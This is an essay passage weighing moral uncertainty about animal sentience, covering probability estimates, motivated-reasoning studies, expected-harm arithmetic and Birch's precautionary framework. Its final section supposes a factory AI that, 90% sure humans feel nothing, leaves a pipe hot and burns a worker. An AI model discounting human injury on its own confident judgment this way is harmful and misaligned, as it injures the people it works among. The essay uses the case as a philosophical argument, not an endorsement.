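In *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, Jemist estimates that Yudkowsky's theory has about a 15% chance of being true. Anyone who shares that estimate, and whose case against animal sentience rests on the theory, can be at most about 15% sure of the denial, even if they are certain of the other premises. Jemist would have preferred a higher number in order to go back to eating KFC, and ends the post by asking someone to explain why chickens are very unlikely to be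 conscious.

The most detailed estimates come from Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017, updated January 2018), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He gave two probabilities for each animal because he thought he might care morally about a slightly wider range of states than those that closely resemble human consciousness.

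| Animal | Probability of consciousness, defined by human examples | Probability of consciousness of a kind he would care about |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |

Muehlhauser hoped to find a good reason to draw a line somewhere in the animal kingdom, such as between animals with and without a cortex. He found none, so his probabilities fall gradually. They are lower for animals that are more distantly related to humans, have less similar brains, behave in less sophisticated ways or have fewer neurons. He found it hard to justify a probability above 95% for any nonhuman species.

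Muehlhauser gave only a 20% to 30% chance that chickens lack consciousness. He calls his numbers "made-up" and says he has little reason to think they are well calibrated, which would mean that about 70% of the things he considers 70% likely turn out to be true. The numbers are also several years old. But he was not unusually generous to animals, and he expected most experts to find his figures for mammals too low.

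The vegan LessWrong reader who had found Soares's case so persuasive demanded much more confidence. He estimated that animals on factory farms go through 100 billion years of experience every year, and argued that people would need odds of about 100,000 to 1 that these animals feel nothing before the expected harm fell to the scale of atrocities such as American slavery.

Dividing 100 billion by 100,000 gives a million years of suffering every year. But this treats a year of a chicken's suffering as equal to a year of a person's. If the chicken's year counted for a thousandth as much, odds of only 100 to 1 would give the same million. Even then, a million years of suffering is a great deal, so it wouldn't follow that people may disregard animals.

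### Why meat eaters should check their confidence

People who eat meat have a motive to believe that animals feel little, and psychologists have found signs that this motive affects their judgment. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow. Those who ate the beef gave the cow lower moral status. Eating it also indirectly reduced their belief that the cow had the mental states needed to suffer.

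Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this up with three studies in *Don't mind meat?* (2012). They first found that people attribute less mental capacity to animals they consider suitable for eating. *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) describes the other two studies. In one, meat eaters attributed less mind to farmed animals when they read that the animals would become meat than when they read that they were grazing in a field. In the other, the researchers asked some participants to eat gourmet beef and others an apple. Those expecting beef attributed less mind to the animals than they had before, and less than those expecting an apple. Bastian and colleagues also report that denying animals' minds made people feel less bad.

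*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024) repeated the first two studies from the 2012 work with samples large enough to detect the effects reliably, and supported the original hypotheses. It did not repeat the beef and apple study, which is the most direct evidence that wanting to eat an animal changes what people believe about it. Other extensions of the 2012 work have found broadly similar results.

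If a person about to eat a hamburger would find it plausible that cows feel nothing whether or not it was true, then its plausibility to them is little evidence about cows. They also can't easily detect this bias by introspection. In Huemer's dialogue, a student who defends eating meat thinks for three seconds and reports no bias. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were also unaware that a stocking's position had influenced them.

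A better check is to compare an animal that people eat with one that they don't. Nothing in the four premises distinguishes pigs from dogs, so someone who is 95% sure that pigs feel nothing but only 60% sure that dogs feel nothing probably didn't base those numbers on a theory of consciousness.

None of this shows that cows feel pain. People can have selfish motives for believing something true, and the arguments for higher-order theories don't depend on what people eat. The participants were judging particular animals, not theories. Yudkowsky's view of newborns also suggests that he didn't adopt his criterion merely to excuse eating meat, since it commits him to a conclusion that most people find much harder to accept. People who love animals also have a motive to see minds in them.

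### Multiplying by the number of animals

According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated in 2022 that humans slaughter 79 billion land vertebrates for food each year. At any one time, about 25 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cows, a billion sheep and a billion pigs are alive. Together, these animals live about 28.5 billion years every year. There are also about 100 billion farmed fish.

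The estimated expected harm to the land animals is 28.5 billion times the probability that they feel anything, times a weight. The weight is how much a year of one animal's suffering counts, if the animal does suffer, compared with a year of human suffering in similar conditions. The table gives the results in years of human suffering per year.

| Probability that the animals feel | Weight of 1 | Weight of one thousandth | Weight of one millionth |
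|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 billion | 14 million | 14,000 |
| 10% | 2.9 billion | 2.9 million | 2,900 |
| 1% | 285 million | 285,000 | 285 |
| 0.001% (about 100,000 to 1 against) | 285,000 | 285 | 0.3 |

The middle of the table represents a person who is 90% sure that animals feel nothing and thinks their suffering would count for a thousandth as much as a human's. By that person's own estimates, farming animals is about as bad as permanently keeping 2.9 million people in the same conditions. Including fish at the same probability and weight would multiply every figure in the table by about 4.5.

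The calculation assumes that nearly all of these lives are bad. Some cows and sheep live well enough, but most of the animals are chickens. The 10% is the probability that the animals suffer, not the share of them that do. If reflection is what matters, either almost all of them suffer or almost none do, so there is a 90% chance that the real figure is near zero and a 10% chance that it is ten times the figure in the table.

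The student in Huemer's dialogue first says that human interests matter a thousand times more than animal interests. When he learns what that implies, he avoids the conclusion by changing the figure to a million. Someone who denies animal sentience faces an additional problem if they give animal interests so little weight. They might do so because animals can't reflect on their pain, but they have already counted that consideration in the 10%. The weight applies only if animals do feel pain, and in that case either animals can reflect after all or pain doesn't require reflection.

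A low weight might still be right for other reasons. An animal's pain might be less intense, or might not disrupt any plans. But Huemer doubts that intelligence itself matters. If two people have equally bad headaches and there is only one pain reliever, it would be odd to give it to the smarter person on the ground that their pain matters more.

Huemer also argues that his student's position requires an unlikely series of claims. The badness of pain has to depend on intelligence, jump about a millionfold at some threshold between farmed animals and humans, and then stop rising. This objection is weaker against the denial, because if animals feel nothing, they have no pain to count and nobody has to explain a millionfold jump.

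Few people make decisions that affect 28.5 billion animals, so one person's diet may be a more useful example. Huemer cites an estimate that Americans eat 31 land animals a year each. Dividing the number of animals alive worldwide by the number slaughtered each year gives an average life of about four months, so 31 animals live for about 11 years in total. With a 10% probability of sentience and a weight of one thousandth relative to human suffering, a year of eating meat is equivalent to about 10 hours of human suffering in factory farm conditions. With a weight of one millionth, it is equivalent to about 35 seconds. These figures assume that if the person ate less meat, farmers would raise proportionally fewer animals.

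The calculation can't settle the moral question of whether a year of meat is worth 10 hours of someone else's suffering. But a person who disregards animals completely treats the 10 hours as zero, which is correct only if the probability or the weight is zero.

### Precaution without a precise probability

Muehlhauser wasn't sure that people should act on such poorly justified probabilities. Birch offers a way to make decisions without them. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about the being to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with octopuses, many crabs and adult insects.

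His framework has three principles. People have a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering intentionally, recklessly or negligently. If their decisions might make a sentience candidate suffer, they have to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. They should decide what is proportionate through an informed, inclusive and democratic process, such as a citizens' panel.

Birch allows for wide disagreement about what is proportionate. A panel would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, whether it does enough, whether it goes further than is reasonably necessary, and whether it is consistent with what people do in other cases. The panel could decide to do nothing, so the framework doesn't imply that farming is wrong, but it does require people to consider the question.

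Birch also rejects the idea that people who think crabs feel nothing may boil them alive while people who disagree may not. Anyone responsible for killing crabs should learn why scientists think crabs might be sentient, and should consider stunning them first. If they refuse and the crabs do suffer, they have been negligent or reckless, however sincere their belief. By the same reasoning, a farmer who is 90% sure that pigs feel nothing must still consider what would happen to the pigs if he were wrong.

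In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) raises a problem with applying precautionary rules to machines. Such a rule needs a probability threshold above which precautions begin, but if estimates of the probability are very uncertain, nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. This is a serious problem for AI systems and perhaps for insects. It matters less for pigs and chickens, because even someone who is 90% sure of the denial gives them a 10% chance of feeling pain, and people rarely dismiss a 10% chance of torturing someone as too small to matter.

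McClelland suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. This question is easier to investigate, and there is already some evidence for farmed animals. If a lame chicken's response to its bad legs is conscious, it almost certainly feels bad. McClelland also discusses not creating beings whose consciousness is uncertain, and contrasts AI with animals, which already exist. But farmers breed nearly all farmed animals on purpose, so people can also choose not to create more chickens.

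### Insects, microbes and the cost of caution

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out that caution alone doesn't determine which mistake to avoid. If fish might feel pain, people who most want to avoid hurting them will restrict fishing, while people who most want to avoid interfering with those who catch and eat fish will wait for stronger evidence. John Stuart Mill thought society should restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, and worried that people would invent speculative harms as an excuse to restrict it.

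This is a good reason not to ban something just because someone can imagine a victim. It is less persuasive when the possible victim is a pig in a small cage, because if the pig is sentient, its liberty is also at stake.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's larger worry is that the reasoning leads to conclusions far beyond what most people would accept. There are about ten billion billion insects. If each has even a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined interests outweigh those of all humans by more than a thousand to one. Even with only a 10% chance that they have this capacity, the expected ratio is about a hundred to one. A panel that represented species in proportion might then think it reasonable to demolish London to save the insects and other animals that die there.

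Microbes are even more numerous. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the philosopher Jeff Sebo's "Pascal's bugging", in which a tiny chance that microbes are sentient, multiplied by their enormous number, seems to make them more important than humans. The name alludes to "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a stranger who demands money by threatening an astronomical number of people. If a tiny chance of a vast harm can outweigh everything else, anyone can justify any demand by describing a vast enough harm.

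One could respond by ignoring extremely small probabilities. That would exclude microbes, but it wouldn't justify ignoring chickens, because a 10% chance is not extremely small. It may not exclude insects either, since Muehlhauser gave fruit flies a 10% chance of consciousness and Birch considers insects realistic candidates. To avoid putting insects first, people have to give them an extremely low weight, reject the idea that many small harms add up to a large one, or limit what morality can require of people.

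These are all defensible, and each might also reduce how much people owe to chickens, but none shows that chickens count for nothing. Someone can refuse to demolish London for the insects and still think people should give hens more space. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no position on whether to accept the radical conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

### The same rule in the hands of an AI

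The reciprocity argument applies to decision rules as well as to moral criteria. Suppose a person thinks anyone who is at least 90% sure that a being feels nothing may give its injuries no weight. The factory AI adopts the same rule and is 90% sure that humans feel nothing, so it leaves the pipe hot to save a little energy, and the worker burns her hand.

She can correctly tell the AI that it is mistaken, but the rule lets the AI act on its confidence, just as it lets her act on hers about pigs. She could add that the rule applies only if the being really does feel nothing, but nobody who is uncertain whether a being feels anything could follow that rule.

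Her best reply is that the AI shouldn't be so confident, because humans talk about their experiences and pigs don't provide that evidence. So 90% confidence might be reasonable about pigs but not about humans, and she could consistently ignore pigs while objecting to the AI. The difference is real, but it doesn't justify the rule, because a very capable AI might have evidence about consciousness that humans lack. It might reasonably become 90% sure that humans feel nothing and still be wrong. If she thinks a 10% chance that she is sentient should protect her in that case, she should accept that the same chance protects the pig.

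An AI that calculated expected harm would count her burn as one-tenth as bad as it would if it were certain that humans feel pain. Even the discounted harm would easily outweigh a small saving in energy, so the AI would cool the pipe. But she might not want the AI to always follow this calculation, because it could then sacrifice her for a vast number of insects or simple computer programs.

She would do better if the AI followed something like Birch's approach, taking any realistic chance of suffering seriously without letting remote possibilities override everything else. Even this would not guarantee that humans come first. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space who applies Birch's principles without favoring humans, and they doubt the visitor would give humans the priority a human panel would. Birch expects animal welfare experts or organizations to speak for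 animals in such decisions, and the worker would presumably want someone to speak for humans if AI systems were deciding.

A defender of farming might answer that a 10% chance of suffering could justify a small sacrifice, such as the AI cooling a pipe, but not a large one, such as people giving up meat. This is consistent only if the defender would also let the AI burn workers when preventing the burns was a large enough burden. But someone who reasons this way no longer disregards animals, and would have to support precautions that require little sacrifice, such as stunning animals properly before slaughter.
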